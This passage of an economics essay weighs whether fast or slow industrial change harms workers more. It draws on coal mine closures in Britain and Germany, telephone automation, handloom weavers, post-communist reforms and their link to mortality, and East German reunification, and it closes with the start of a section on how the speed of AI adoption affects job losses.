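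At the rate Lehr and Restrepo inferred for workers facing Chinese competition, 12 percent would have moved to other work during a seven-year shock and 22 percent during a fourteen-year one. Including retirements, 24 and 42 percent would have left. The slower shock would have given many more people time to leave, but more than half would still have been in the affected jobs when it ended.

Compensation could have reached the rest at either speed. Trade Adjustment Assistance hardly grew in response to Chinese competition, and nothing suggests that it would have grown more if the imports had arrived more slowly. The Finnish results complicate compensation, as Costinot and colleagues note in their slides. A national programme that pays the same to everyone whose employer lost business works well if those workers suffer equally everywhere, but it pays too little in hard-hit areas if they suffer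 more there.

The reply is weaker when the benefits of speed are small. According to Brookings' *On the persistence of the China shock*, Chinese imports produced a small overall gain for the American economy. Receiving that gain a few years later would have cost little, so even a modest reduction in harm could have justified a slower shock. Delay would have cost more in Canada, where output per worker rose by 15 percent in the industries with the deepest tariff cuts.

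A shock also has to be slowed before it does most of its damage. *Places versus people* reviews studies that give little support for using import tariffs to remedy regional joblessness once the jobs have gone.

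## Did slow industrial decline hurt less than sudden closure?

Coal mining in Britain and West Germany shrank at almost the same pace between 1957 and 1980. Britain then closed nearly all its mines within about fifteen years, while Germany took almost forty. Most of the German mines were in the industrial Ruhr region.

| Year | Coal jobs in Britain | Hard coal jobs in West Germany |
|---|---|---|
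| 1957 | about 700,000 | about 600,000 |
| 1970 | about 290,000 | about 250,000 |
| 1980 | 237,000 | about 190,000 |
| Mid-1990s | about 25,000 | about 90,000 |
| 2018 | almost none | a few thousand |

British mines closed faster after the miners lost a year-long strike in 1985. The government began withdrawing its subsidies, and a third of the mines closed in two years. In Germany, governments, mining companies and the miners' union agreed to shrink the industry gradually without compulsory layoffs. The last Ruhr mine closed in December 2018.

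### What British miners lost

*Job displacement costs of phasing out coal* (Rud, Simmons and colleagues, 2022) compared about 2,150 British miners who lost their jobs between 1979 and 1995 with similar manual workers in manufacturing. The miners earned 80 to 90 percent less in the first year after displacement, and 20 to 30 percent less fifteen years later. Their discounted loss over the fifteen years was four to six years' pay. The displaced American men in Davis and von Wachter's study lost 1.7 years' pay over twenty years.

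The estimate ranges from four to six because some miners disappear from the pay records. The higher figure counts them as earning nothing, although a few may have been self-employed. The lower figure leaves out miners who did not return to work within four years. Even miners who found work earned about 40 percent less at first and 20 percent less after fifteen years.

Miners who lost their jobs around the time of the strike, when closures were about to peak, lost more than those displaced in the late 1970s or early 1990s. Competition among many displaced miners for the same jobs would produce this pattern, but so would weak demand, since national unemployment was above 11 percent in the mid-1980s. The strikers had also just gone a year without pay, so they could not hold out long for a good job.

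Many former miners stopped looking for work. According to research that Rud and colleagues cite, only about 30 percent of the men who had been miners in 1981 had jobs in 1991, and about half were permanently sick or had retired early. *Changes in the profile of men claiming incapacity benefit* describes the same response across the coalfields, where men moved into "permanent sickness" rather than recorded unemployment. Times Higher Education reported that the English and Welsh coalfields also lost one in eleven of their working-age men to migration between 1981 and 1991.

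### Why speed and compensation moved together

Comparable earnings estimates for Ruhr miners are hard to find and could mislead anyway. From the early 1970s, German underground miners could leave at 50 with a government payment that lasted until their pension began. A man who took it had no earnings, so a study like the British one would show a very large loss. He was much better off than a British miner on sickness benefits, but both had stopped working when they might have worked for another ten or fifteen years.

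Germany therefore differed from Britain in compensation as well as speed, though British miners did receive redundancy payments, often £1,000 for each year of service in the mid-1980s. These payments don't count as earnings, so the British estimates overstate the loss of income.

The slow pace also made early retirement possible on such a scale. Suppose a mining company's workers are spread evenly between the ages of 20 and 50, and the company stops hiring. Half of them will reach 50 within fifteen years, but only a tenth will within three. A government that closed the mines in three years could still pay the other nine-tenths, but it would have to support some of them for almost thirty years or find them other work. The comparison can't separate the effect of pace from the effect of money, but a faster run-down would have made the German form of compensation far more expensive.

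The slow run-down was also expensive. German coal cost much more than imported coal, and in the mid-2000s the industry received over €2 billion a year in subsidies for fewer than 40,000 workers. That is more than €50,000 a year per worker, well above the average German wage at the time, although some of the money was spent on closing mines. In the worked example's terms, f was high. For the same money, the government could have closed the mines and paid every miner his full wage.

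### The closures of the 1960s

Britain and Germany both lost nearly 60 percent of their coal jobs between 1957 and 1970, as the first two rows of the table show. This complicates the usual contrast between harsh closures in Britain and gradual ones in Germany. Britain lost about 30,000 coal jobs a year in that period, roughly twice its annual loss between 1980 and 1994, but the earlier closures did not become a national symbol of ruin.

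One likely reason is that other employers were hiring. Unemployment was around 2 percent or lower in both countries for most of the 1960s, and a miner who lost his job could often move to another pit or to a factory. In the Ruhr, the car maker Opel opened a large plant in Bochum in 1962, partly on former colliery land.

Mining employment in Britain fell by about 7 percent a year in the 1960s, compared with about 15 percent after 1980, so more of the earlier cuts could come through attrition. The pay records that Rud and colleagues used also start only in 1975, so they can't show how the earlier miners fared. Still, the 1960s suggest that a large number of job losses each year does much less harm when demand for labour is strong. Some of the harm that people attribute to the speed of the 1980s closures probably came from weak demand for labour at the time.

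### Telephone exchanges that changed overnight

In the early twentieth century, American telephone operators connected each call by plugging wires into a switchboard. AT&T, the dominant telephone company, began installing machinery that let callers dial for themselves. In cities of up to 100,000 people, it typically switched everyone over at once, which took a few minutes.

The technology for replacing telephone operators with machines dates to the 1880s (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021, *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*), but machines served only 32 percent of AT&T's telephones by 1930 and 60 percent by 1940, and the company did not finish the change until 1978. Chicago Booth's *Are We Facing an AI Nightmare?* uses the operators as an example of how slowly firms adopt new technology. The change was slow across the national network, but an operator in a particular city could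 have her switchboard disconnected between one call and the next.

In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) used family trees to track these women across censuses, because most women changed their names when they married. They compared operators in cities that switched with operators in cities that did not, and with working women from the same neighbourhoods.

The number of young operators in a city fell by 50 to 80 percent as soon as it switched. Ten years later, women who had been operators before the switch were about 4 percentage points less likely to be working than they would otherwise have been, and those who had been over 25 were about 7 points less likely. Those still working tended to be in occupations that paid about 5 percent less.

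These losses look small next to the miners', partly because they are averages over all operators, including the many who would have left anyway. Turnover was as high as 40 percent a year, according to AT&T's own memos. An operator who had planned to stay for thirty years lost much more than the average.

Women who entered the labour market after the switch were about as likely to have a job as earlier cohorts. More of them became typists and secretaries, and more of the youngest worked in restaurants, which paid less. Feigenbaum and Gross found no clear fall in wages, although their data could not rule out a change of 10 percent in either direction. They think employers found new work for the young women the telephone company no longer hired. A doctor, for example, might have been able to hire a stenographer for the first time.

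The main comparison is between abrupt automation and none, so it doesn't show what a gradual switch would have done. But AT&T converted the larger cities in stages, and employment among later cohorts held up there too, which suggests that abruptness made little difference to newcomers.

The slow national spread probably helped women already working as operators. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, but Lowell, ten miles away, kept its operators until 1939. In a government survey of 78 displaced operators, 18 were back with the telephone company a year later, some of them in other cities. If AT&T had switched the whole country in one year, few could have returned. The switch also took two to three years to prepare, which gave the company time to help operators find other jobs.

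The Depression again shows the importance of demand. In the cities where it was most severe, young women's employment did fall after the switch.

### Occupations that shrank over decades

Most declining occupations have no closing date. *Individual consequences of occupational decline* (Edin, Evans and colleagues, 2023) compared the earnings, from 1986 to 2013, of Swedish workers whose occupations later lost jobs with those of similar workers in other occupations. On average, the decline reduced workers' total earnings by no more than 2 to 5 percent.

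Over 28 years, that amounts to between 0.5 and 1.5 years' pay. If the loss was spread evenly, discounting it at 5 percent a year, the rate used in the British and American studies, reduces it to between 0.3 and 0.8 years' pay. The British miners lost at least five times as much.

The Swedish figure covers everyone who started in a declining occupation, including people who never lost a job, while the British figure covers only men who did. This difference explains little of the gap if about nine in ten miners were displaced, because the average loss across all miners would still be around four or five years' pay. Two other differences could explain more. Swedish workers lose less than most after any layoff, as Bertheau and colleagues found, and a shrinking occupation is usually spread across many towns, whereas a mine often employed most of the men in a village.

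Losses also differed greatly within occupations. Workers who started near the bottom of their occupation's pay range lost considerably more than the average, about 8 to 11 percent of their earnings over the period. A slow decline gives everyone time to find other work, but the workers whom other employers want to hire benefit most.

*Where Have the Middle-Wage Workers Gone?* (Cortes, 2016) followed Americans in routine jobs, such as clerical and production work that follows set procedures, from the 1970s to the 2000s. People who stayed in these jobs had slower wage growth than people who stayed in other kinds of work. Those who moved to professional and managerial jobs soon earned more than those who stayed. Those who moved to service jobs took a pay cut at first, but over about ten years their wages grew faster than those of the people who stayed.

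People with the best prospects elsewhere are the most likely to leave, so those who stayed might not have done as well if they had left too. If they could have, some of them stayed too long, and a sharper decline might have pushed them out sooner. But they might have done even worse if they had all been forced out in the same year.

### The handloom weavers

British handloom cotton weavers may be the best historical example for advocates of a fast transition. Their trade took half a century to disappear, and people kept joining it while pay collapsed. In estimates published in 1910, the statistician George Henry Wood put a weaver's average earnings at about 20 shillings a week in 1806, just over 8 in 1820 and about 6 in 1830. Prices also fell, but by far less.

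| Year | Handloom weavers in cotton | Power looms |
|---|---|---|
| 1806 | about 180,000 | very few |
| 1820 | about 240,000 | about 14,000 |
| 1830 | about 240,000 | about 55,000 |
| 1850 | about 40,000 | about 250,000 |

If the power loom had taken over within five years, tens of thousands of people might never have learned to weave by hand. The original weavers would have suffered badly, but there were fewer of them than there were later. This is a national example of the danger described earlier, that a declining trade keeps recruiting. Low pay even prolonged the decline, because factory owners had less reason to buy machines when hand weavers would work for 6 shillings a week.

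The dates weaken this argument. Most of the fall in pay came before 1820, when there was still only one power loom for every seventeen hand weavers. In the late eighteenth century, machines had made yarn cheap and created a great demand for weavers. The work was easy to learn and could be done at home, so many people took it up, including migrants from Ireland and, after 1815, discharged soldiers. This overcrowding alone would probably have lowered pay a great deal. The 1820s fit the case for speed better, because the number of power looms roughly quadrupled while the number of hand weavers hardly changed.

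A clearer warning also probably would not have kept people out, since a fall of more than half in pay is hard to miss. Many people presumably became weavers because other work, such as casual farm work, was worse or unavailable. A sudden collapse would have taken weaving away without giving them a better job. In 1841 a royal commission urged weavers to keep their children out of the trade, but the number of weavers was already falling quickly.

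In 1806, only a ban could have ended hand weaving quickly. Early power looms broke threads and could weave only coarser cloth, and engineers needed decades to improve them.

Machines took over most cotton spinning within about a generation, but the harm to hand spinners lasted longer. The historian Benjamin Schneider estimates, in *Technological Unemployment in the British Industrial Revolution* (2023), that hand spinning employed up to 8 percent of the population around 1770, mostly women and children. Unemployment had appeared by the 1780s, and in many places women were still short of work in the mid-1830s. Wool spinning mechanised later than cotton, which explains only part of that long period.

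In *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) emphasise the weavers' lack of other good jobs more than the pace of mechanisation. They note that cotton weavers' real wages did not rise for decades, although cotton became one of Britain's largest industries. They argue that automation raises wages only when it comes with new tasks for workers or enough hiring elsewhere. For a long time, the weavers lacked both the new tasks and the hiring elsewhere that the operators' successors had.

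The weavers are therefore good evidence that a slow decline can draw in new victims, but their case gives little support to the claim that a fast one would have done less total harm.

### The places left behind

The British coalfields have had more than thirty years to recover. Fothergill, Gore and Leather (2024), in *The State of the Coalfields 2024*, compare them with the rest of the country:

| Measure, 2023 | Former coalfields | Great Britain |
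|---|---|---|
| Working-age adults in work, excluding students | 77.4% | 80.2% |
| Official unemployment rate | 3.7% | 3.8% |
| Working-age adults on incapacity benefits | 11.3% | 8.1% |
| Working-age adults on any out-of-work benefit | 16.6% | 13.3% |

Hourly pay for full-time workers is also 6 to 7 percent below average. Almost all the former miners have reached pension age, so these figures mostly describe people who never worked in a mine. Fothergill and colleagues explain that ex-miners made many of the early additional incapacity claims. Competition for the remaining jobs then pushed out less healthy workers in other trades, and eventually women. Beatty and Fothergill (2017) argue that the loss of industrial jobs has kept welfare spending higher in this way ever since, adding to the budget problems of successive governments.

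The Ruhr closed its mines more slowly, but its unemployment rate was still nearly twice the German average in 2018, when the last mine closed. The region had also lost much of its steel industry, so coal does not fully explain the gap. But even at the slower pace, the Ruhr clearly did not gain enough new employers to replace the mines.

Location may matter more than the pace of decline. Aylesham, in Kent, and Maerdy, at the head of a Welsh valley, both owed their existence to coal. Aylesham's colliery closed in 1987 and Maerdy's in 1990. In 2021, 76 percent of working-age adults in Aylesham had jobs, compared with 53 percent in Maerdy. Aylesham is better connected, with three towns within commuting distance and a direct train to London.

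### Who benefits from a slower decline?

Slow decline most clearly benefits people in mid-career whose skills have little value elsewhere. The British miners lost far more than the Swedish workers, and older operators lost more than younger ones. Compensation, labour markets and demand explain some of the difference between countries, and nobody can say how much of it is due to speed. But the benefit of attrition does not depend on the details of German or Swedish policy.

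A slower decline does not help everyone in this group. Swedish workers at the bottom of their occupations lost the most despite having years to adjust, and pay fell by two-thirds for weavers who stayed. A person who can't get a better job at any point in a twenty-year decline gains little from the extra time unless someone pays for retraining or retirement.

For people who have not yet entered the trade, the evidence suggests that sudden closure does less harm. Young women coped well when telephone operator jobs ended suddenly, while slow decline drew new people into handloom weaving. But an industry can protect newcomers without dismissing its existing workers early. Germany's mines could have stopped taking apprentices decades before they closed.

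Even a distant closing date affects workers before it arrives. In *Earnings lost in the green transition*, Triantafyllou (2026) studied Germany's 2020 law to end coal-fired power by 2038. Affected workers' annual earnings fell by 8.6 percent relative to those of other workers, with almost all of the loss among people in electricity generation rather than miners. That average includes people who kept their jobs, so displaced workers presumably lost more. Advance notice also lets employers cut back sooner.

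## What do the rapid liberalisations after communism show?

Under communism, planners set most prices, the state owned almost every large firm, and private trade was largely illegal. Nearly thirty countries have moved away from that system since the late 1970s, some within a few years and others over decades. Economists can therefore compare whole countries that changed at different speeds, whereas studies of trade shocks mostly compare places within one country.

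Shock therapy, or the "big bang", means freeing prices, opening trade and privatising state firms within a year or two. Gradualists wanted much the same reforms in stages. In *Recovery and Growth in Transition*, Havrylyshyn (2001) found that economists agreed on the core elements of the transition but still disagreed about how and in what order to carry them out.

Few countries carried out all their reforms at the same speed. Poland freed most of its prices on 1 January 1990 but took more than a decade to privatise many of its large firms.

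### The danger of stopping halfway

In October 1989, Polish prices rose by more than 50 percent in a month, and shops were often empty. Jeffrey Sachs, an American economist who advised the new government, argued that Poland had no working system left to reform gradually and that the reforms depended on one another. If the government freed prices but kept imports out, state monopolies could charge what they liked. If it opened trade but went on subsidising loss-making factories, those factories would keep using materials that better firms needed. Sachs thought the government had to act quickly because the public would tolerate hardship only briefly. Goods soon returned to Polish shops, but unemployment rose from almost nothing to about 16 percent by the end of 1993.

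Hellman (1998), in *Winners Take All*, argued that the people who gained early from such reforms were a greater danger to them than the voters who were hurt. Many economists had feared that those voters would reverse the reforms. If the government frees exports but not domestic prices, a manager could buy oil at home for a controlled price of $3 a barrel, export it for $18, and make $15 a barrel without producing anything. He would have a strong reason to support free exports and then resist free prices. Other managers took cheap state credit meant for production and lent it out at high interest, and local officials kept competitors out to protect their own monopolies.

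Hellman grouped the countries by how far they had liberalised, and compared their output and their Gini coefficients, a standard measure of income inequality:

| Extent of reform | Output in 1994 (1989 = 100) | Rise in Gini coefficient, 1987–88 to 1993–94 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced | 83 | 18% |
| High intermediate | 65 | 43% |
| Low intermediate | 57 | 53% |
| Slow | 72 | 30% |

Voters removed reforming governments in six of the eleven countries that had liberalised most, but the World Bank's reform scores fell in only two countries between 1989 and 1994, and only slightly. Voters who lost out from the reforms were apparently a smaller obstacle than economists had feared.

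Hellman cautioned that these figures cannot establish causation. They also measure how complete a reform was, not how fast it went. Countries that had barely started reforming lost less output than countries that were halfway through. The argument for speed is that a slow reform keeps a country halfway through for more years, and those years add to f in the worked example.

A fast start can still lead to a long halfway period. Russia freed most prices in January 1992, but Yegor Gaidar, who led the reforms, lost his post within the year and the programme stalled. Inequality in Russia doubled, and the richest fifth's share of income rose by 20 percentage points.

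### Why gradualists wanted to go more slowly

A government can abolish a price control by decree, but it needs years to build honest courts, a tax service and competent bank supervision. Joseph Stiglitz, then chief economist of the World Bank, argued in 1999 that Russia had privatised before it had the institutions to make private ownership work. New owners could often make more by stripping a firm's assets than by running it. In *Transition and Economics* (2000), Gérard Roland argued that when nobody knows which reforms will work, people who would reject the whole programme may accept a trial that the government can still reverse. If the trial succeeds, it wins support for the next step.

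Popov argues in *Shock Therapy Versus Gradualism Reconsidered* that investment limits how fast competitive firms can expand, however quickly the old factories close. Suppose a fifth of an economy's output comes from factories that cannot survive at market prices. If new investment equals 10 percent of output each year, all of it goes to competitive firms, and every $3 invested adds $1 to yearly output, those firms can add only about 3.3 percent of total output a year.

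| Yearly fall in output at the old factories | Lowest total output (start = 100) | Time to recover | Cumulative shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 83 | 7 years | 59% of a year's output |
| 30% | 96 | About 5 years | 13% of a year's output |
| 10% | No fall | None needed | None |

The last column uses Popov's formula to add up how far output stays below its starting level in each later year. A 10 percent decline is the rate at which the old machines wear out, so it happens if no one replaces them. A slower decline would mean investing new money in factories with no future.

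Popov's example leaves out any benefit of closing a factory early. It counts the old factories' output at full value, but some communist factories used materials worth more than the goods they made. Closing one of those raises national income immediately. The example also shows why scale matters, since a country with few old factories could close them all at once without exceeding what its investment could replace.

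China tried something close to the gradual path. Under its dual-track system, a steel mill had to deliver a fixed quota to the state at the official price but could sell anything above that at the market price. This gave the mill a reason to produce more, while customers who depended on cheap planned steel still got it. In *How China Escaped Shock Therapy* (2021), the economist Isabella Weber describes how reformers nearly freed prices all at once in the 1980s. A push to do so in 1988 set off panic buying, and the government retreated. Weber argues that China succeeded by freeing less important goods first while the state kept stabilising the prices of essentials such as grain.

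Dual pricing gave Chinese officials the same opportunities for profit that Hellman described, and anger at their profiteering helped fuel the protests of 1989. But the state could still enforce its quotas, and the planned share of the economy shrank as the market grew. Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny (1992), whose work Popov reviews, showed that when a government cannot enforce quotas, suppliers sell to private buyers instead, state factories run short of materials, and total output falls. By 1991 the Soviet government had lost much of its power to enforce its orders, so Russia may no longer have been able to follow China's approach.

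China also started with a much larger share of its workers in farming, about 70 percent in 1978 compared with about one in seven in Russia in 1990. Sachs and Wing Thye Woo argued in 1994 that this difference explained China's success better than gradualism did, because new firms could recruit from the countryside without old ones having to close. Some Chinese reforms were also fast. Nearly all farmland passed from collectives to households in about five years. The large layoffs came later. State employment fell from about 113 million in 1995 to about 76 million in 2001, by which time the private economy was far larger.

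Vietnam freed most prices at once in 1989, shortly before Poland did, and Popov reports that its economy still grew by 5 to 6 percent a year. Industry apart from oil shrank by 6 percent in 1989, but farming grew strongly. Like China, Vietnam was mostly rural and kept a strong state, so those features may matter more than the speed of price reform.

### What happened to output

| Country | Pace of reform | Fall in output | Lowest point | Back to 1989 output by 2004–05? |
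|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | Fast, except for large privatisations | About 18% | 1991 | Yes |
| Czech Republic | Fast, including privatisation | About 13% | Early 1990s | Yes |
| Baltic states | Fast | 36–60% | 1993–94 | Estonia only |
| Russia | Fast start, then stalled | More than 40% | 1998 | No |
| Ukraine | Delayed until 1994, then gradual | About 60% | 1999 | No |
| Uzbekistan | Slow | About 18% | 1995 | Yes |
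| China | Gradual | None | None | Yes |

Output fell by about 18 percent in both Poland, a standard example of fast reform, and Uzbekistan, a standard example of slow reform. On official growth figures, Poland lost about two-thirds of a year's output in total before it regained its 1989 level in 1996. Uzbekistan took until about 2001 and lost about a full year's output. The faster reformer therefore had a somewhat smaller cumulative loss, if the Uzbek statistics are reliable.

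Comparing other pairs of countries leads to different conclusions. The Baltic states reformed about as decisively as Poland but lost at least twice as much output. They had traded mainly with other Soviet republics and, like Finland, lost those customers almost at once. Ukraine delayed reform and did worst of all. Uzbekistan, by contrast, had cotton and gold that it could sell anywhere.

Havrylyshyn, Meng and Tupy made a broad case for rapid reform in *25 Years of Reforms in Ex-Communist Countries* (2016), a paper for the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank. Central Europe and the Baltic states had shorter recessions than the slower reformers and ended with higher incomes. The share of people living on less than $2 a day stayed very low in Central Europe but peaked above 40 percent in the slower-reforming parts of the former Soviet Union. The paper also argues that official figures overstate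 the fall in output everywhere, because communist planners had exaggerated production and statisticians later missed much of the unofficial economy.

The same paper answers Stiglitz's argument about institutions. No post-communist country built good institutions first and freed its markets afterwards, so nobody can test that order directly. The countries that liberalised fastest also ended up with the best courts and the least corruption. This could mean that fast liberalisation helps institutions grow, or that the same committed governments pursued both fast liberalisation and better institutions. The prospect of joining the European Union also encouraged both.

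It is hard to decide which countries reformed quickly. The Cato Institute paper uses a reform scale from 1 to 4.3 and calls a country a rapid reformer if its score rose by at least one point in the first three or four years. Hungary qualifies, but Hellman describes its government as rejecting the radical approach and reforming gradually. Slovenia and Croatia started ahead of the others and count as rapid because they had caught up by 1995, so the label partly describes how far a country had reformed.

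Popov tried to separate the effect of liberalisation from that of starting conditions in 28 countries. He measured how distorted each economy had been by military spending, excessive heavy industry and trade within the Soviet bloc. These distortions, inflation, and the strength of the rule of law relative to democracy explained 83 percent of the differences between countries in how output changed from 1989 to 1996. Adding a measure of liberalisation explained nothing more. Some versions of the analysis also included war, which was associated with much lower output. From the mid-1990s, when most economies were recovering, further liberalisation was associated with faster growth.

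Popov's method may hide some effects of policy. Ending high inflation was one of the main aims of shock therapy, so a comparison between countries with equal inflation ignores one of its possible benefits. His measure of the rule of law covers 1989 to 1997, so a botched reform could have lowered it, in which case the comparison would also ignore some of the harm. The study also has few countries for the number of explanations it tests.

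Even studies of privatisation alone disagree. Godoy and Stiglitz (2006), in *Growth, Initial Conditions, Law and Speed of Privatization in Transition Countries*, found that countries that privatised faster grew more slowly, and that legal institutions mattered a great deal. They criticised earlier work for confusing the speed of privatisation with its level. But *Methods of Privatization and Economic Growth in Transition Economies* (2005) found that mass privatisation raised growth in 23 countries between 1990 and 2003. Because their results conflict, these studies give little guidance on how fast a government should privatise.

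### Did fast privatisation cost lives?

Deaths in Russia rose by 40 percent between 1990 and 1994, mainly among working-age men. Across Eastern Europe, about seven million more people died in the 1990s than expected, according to *Deindustrialisation and the post-socialist mortality crisis* (Scheiring, Azarova and colleagues, 2023).

In *Mass privatisation and the post-communist mortality crisis* (2009), Stuckler, King and McKee attributed part of the increase to the speed of privatisation. They compared death rates among men aged 15 to 59 in post-communist countries from 1989 to 2002. They counted a country as a mass privatiser if it transferred at least a quarter of its large state firms within two years, using vouchers and giveaways to insiders. After adjusting for other reforms, changes in income and starting conditions, they associated mass privatisation with a 12.8 percent rise in male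 mortality. They thought unemployment was a likely cause, since male unemployment rose by 56 percent after mass privatisation. In countries where more than 45 percent of people belonged to a social organisation, the associated rise in male mortality was 3.4 percent and not reliably different from zero.

The economists John Earle and Scott Gehlbach replied in *Did Mass Privatisation Really Increase Post-Communist Mortality?* (2010). They noted that the original association appeared only in the former Soviet Union, and reanalysed those countries with three changes. They recoded mass privatisation to match its published definition, allowed a year or two for it to affect deaths, and adjusted for each country's long-term mortality trend. Any one change weakened the association considerably, and any two removed it. When they combined a two-year delay with the trend adjustment, privatisation even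 appeared to lower mortality.

Earle and Gehlbach's longer working paper, *Mass Privatisation and the Post-Communist Mortality Crisis* (2010), found no sign that privatisation had raised mortality across Russian regions in the early 1990s, and little support for the unemployment explanation. According to the World Bank's *The dubious link between privatization and mortality*, Earle pointed out that mass privatisation had usually left employment unchanged or higher. *Did mass privatisation really increase post-communist male mortality?*, by Gerry, Mickiewicz and Nikoloski, also re-examined the claim with the same data.

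Adjusting for national trends can remove a real effect that builds up over several years, so the reply does not prove that privatisation was harmless. But a result that disappears after two reasonable changes is weak evidence of harm.

Alcohol is the main rival explanation. Mikhail Gorbachev's government restricted the production and sale of alcohol from 1985, and deaths fell. When the campaign lapsed, many heavy drinkers it had kept alive probably died within a few years. Bhattacharya, Gathmann and Miller conclude in *The Gorbachev anti-alcohol campaign and Russia's mortality crisis* that the end of the campaign explains a large share of the extra deaths. *The Huge Reduction in Adult Male Mortality in Belarus and Russia* describes a "mortality wave" from the campaign in Belarus too, although Belarus barely reformed its economy.

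Alcohol and fast reform partly overlap as explanations. *The changing relation between alcohol and life expectancy in Russia in 1965–2017* describes how state controls on alcohol disappeared almost immediately after the Soviet collapse, and kiosks began selling it cheaply everywhere. People were losing their jobs, wages and savings at the same time. If men died because vodka had suddenly become cheap, the speed of liberalisation contributed to their deaths even if privatisation did not.

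### Twenty Russian towns

Comparing towns within Russia avoids many of the differences between countries. *The effect of rapid privatisation on mortality in mono-industrial towns* (Azarova, Irdam and colleagues, 2017) compared twenty towns in European Russia, each dominated by one employer. All three researchers behind the 2009 study worked on it, as did Popov.

In ten of the towns, the main employer had transferred at least 90 percent of its shares within two years, while in the other ten it had transferred less than 50 percent in any two years. Azarova and colleagues matched the towns on eight conditions that predict mortality, mostly measured in 1991. Death records could not show who had lived where, so interviewers visited nearly 14,000 households and asked about parents, siblings and partners. The main analysis covers 12,086 men aged 20 to 69 in 1992.

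By the end of 1998, 106 of every 1,000 men in the fast towns had died, compared with 93 in the slow towns. After adjusting for age, education and occupation, Azarova and colleagues estimated that the death rate was 17 percent higher in the fast towns, with a margin of error from 5 to 31 percent. When they also adjusted for drinking, smoking, marriage and poverty, the difference fell to 13 percent. The estimate for women was similar but less certain, because fewer women died.

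Two checks support the result. The towns had similar mortality between 1985 and 1991, before any privatisation. Relatives who had lived elsewhere for much of the 1990s died at the same rate, whichever kind of town their families came from. The anti-alcohol campaign covered the whole country, so it could explain a national surge in deaths but not a gap between matched towns.

From 1999 to 2006, men in the fast towns were still 18 percent more likely to die in a given period than men in the slow towns. If slow privatisation had only postponed the deaths, deaths in the slow towns should have started to catch up.

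It is less clear that speed caused the gap. Firms in the slow towns may still have been partly state-owned in 1998. If so, the two groups of towns differed in how much they had privatised as well as how fast. Many large Soviet employers ran clinics, housing and nurseries, and a firm that stayed in state hands might have kept them open longer. Unemployment is an unlikely explanation, since about 13 percent of men were out of work in both groups. The study also covers only twenty towns, and when Azarova and colleagues allowed for other differences between them, the margin of error widened to between 1 and 36 percent.

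The town study is better evidence than the comparison of countries, and it suggests that fast privatisation more likely than not increased male deaths. But a difference of 13 to 21 percent between two kinds of town can explain only part of a 40 percent national rise. How fast a country liberalised also does not, on its own, predict a mortality crisis. Poland and the Czech Republic both liberalised quickly, and the Czechs gave away much of their industry through vouchers, but *Between 'Pioneers' of the Cardiovascular Revolution and Its 'Late Followers'* found that mortality fell fairly steadily in both countries.

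### East Germany

East Germany had perhaps the fastest transition. On 1 July 1990 it adopted West Germany's currency, and three months later it joined the West German state. It therefore got courts, banks and welfare offices almost ready-made. A public agency, the Treuhandanstalt, sold or closed nearly all the state's firms by the end of 1994.

Industrial output fell by about half within months. Employment fell from nearly 10 million in 1989 to between 6 and 7 million in 1993, and unemployment stayed high until well into the 2000s. On balance, more than a million people moved west, and annual births more than halved within a few years.

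The terms of the union made the shock larger as well as faster. East German wages were converted into West German marks at one to one and then rose quickly, although East German workers produced far less per hour than West Germans. In *East Germany in from the Cold* (1991), George Akerlof and colleagues estimated that only about 8 percent of workers in the large industrial groups worked for employers that could cover even their day-to-day costs. Poland could devalue its currency to keep factories in business, but East Germany no longer had its own currency. Akerlof and colleagues proposed temporary wage subsidies to slow job losses, but the government did not adopt them on any large scale.

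The German government supported East Germans after they lost their jobs. West Germany transferred roughly 4 percent of its output to the east each year, which in the early 1990s equalled about half of East Germany's own output. Hundreds of thousands of older workers took early retirement. Average household income in the east rose to about four-fifths of the western level by the mid-1990s, and life expectancy increased quickly. Mass job loss did not have to lead to a mortality crisis like Russia's when the state kept paying pensions and running hospitals.

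East Germany is the clearest case of a sudden shock that drew generous compensation. But East Germans received it because they, unlike Poles, had become citizens of a rich country with almost four times East Germany's population. They would have been citizens of that country in a slower transition too.

Money did not end the discontent of many East Germans. In a survey the federal government published in 2019, 57 percent said they felt like second-class citizens. In the 2025 federal election, the far-right party Alternative for Germany won about a third of the eastern vote, nearly twice its share in the west. Some of this discontent may come from how people lost their jobs and status in the early 1990s. But the economists Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln found in 2007 that four decades of communism had also shaped attitudes, and nobody knows how a slower union would have affected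 the discontent.

### Losses that later growth cannot repair

Going slowly has an extra advantage when harm is permanent, because a government can learn from the early results. If deaths rise in the first towns to privatise, it can pause before privatising elsewhere. A government that gives away most of its industry in two years finishes before the mortality statistics are available, and it can rarely get the firms back.

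This argument is strongest for privatising large firms. The evidence on whether privatising them quickly raises growth is contradictory, while the best available study found about 14 extra deaths for every 1,000 men within seven years. Poland delayed many of its large privatisations and still recovered sooner than almost any other post-communist country. In Hungary, *The Wounds of Post-Socialism* found that women in towns where the state kept ownership for longer had about 26 percent lower odds of dying than women in towns dominated by domestic private owners.

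The case for gradual reform is weaker when prices are already out of control. Polish shops were empty in 1989, and waiting would have kept them empty. The case is also weaker when a government is losing its authority, because it may not be able to carry out the later stages of a gradual plan.

Delay can do permanent damage if it gives early winners time to take over the state. Ukraine put off reform and then moved slowly, and a small group of very rich owners came to dominate its politics. Russia began fast but ended up with a similar group. Hungary reformed in stages without such a group taking control, and China kept reforming even though officials profited from its two sets of prices. The Hungarian and Chinese governments could still make further reforms after some people had begun to profit from earlier ones.

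## How much does the speed of AI adoption change the expected harm to workers?

Few models of AI and work vary speed alone. Their faster scenarios usually contain more automation as well.

### Quits, layoffs and slow wages

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) simulates the American economy month by month to 2030. It divides workers between cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), which employ 62 percent of them and face AI directly, and all other occupations, such as construction and cooking, which do not.

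When AI takes over cognitive tasks, employers need fewer cognitive workers at current pay. A large enough pay cut would keep all of them employed, but each year wages move only half of the remaining way to that level. In the meantime firms shrink, first by not replacing people who quit. About 0.63 percent of cognitive workers quit each month in normal times. If a firm with 1,000 of them needs 20 fewer next month, about six quit and it lays off 14, but if it needs only five fewer, it doesn't have to lay anyone off.

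People are less willing to quit when jobs are scarce. In the model, halving cognitive workers' chances of finding a job reduces their quits by a little more than a quarter, so more of the decline has to come from layoffs at a time when work is hard to find.

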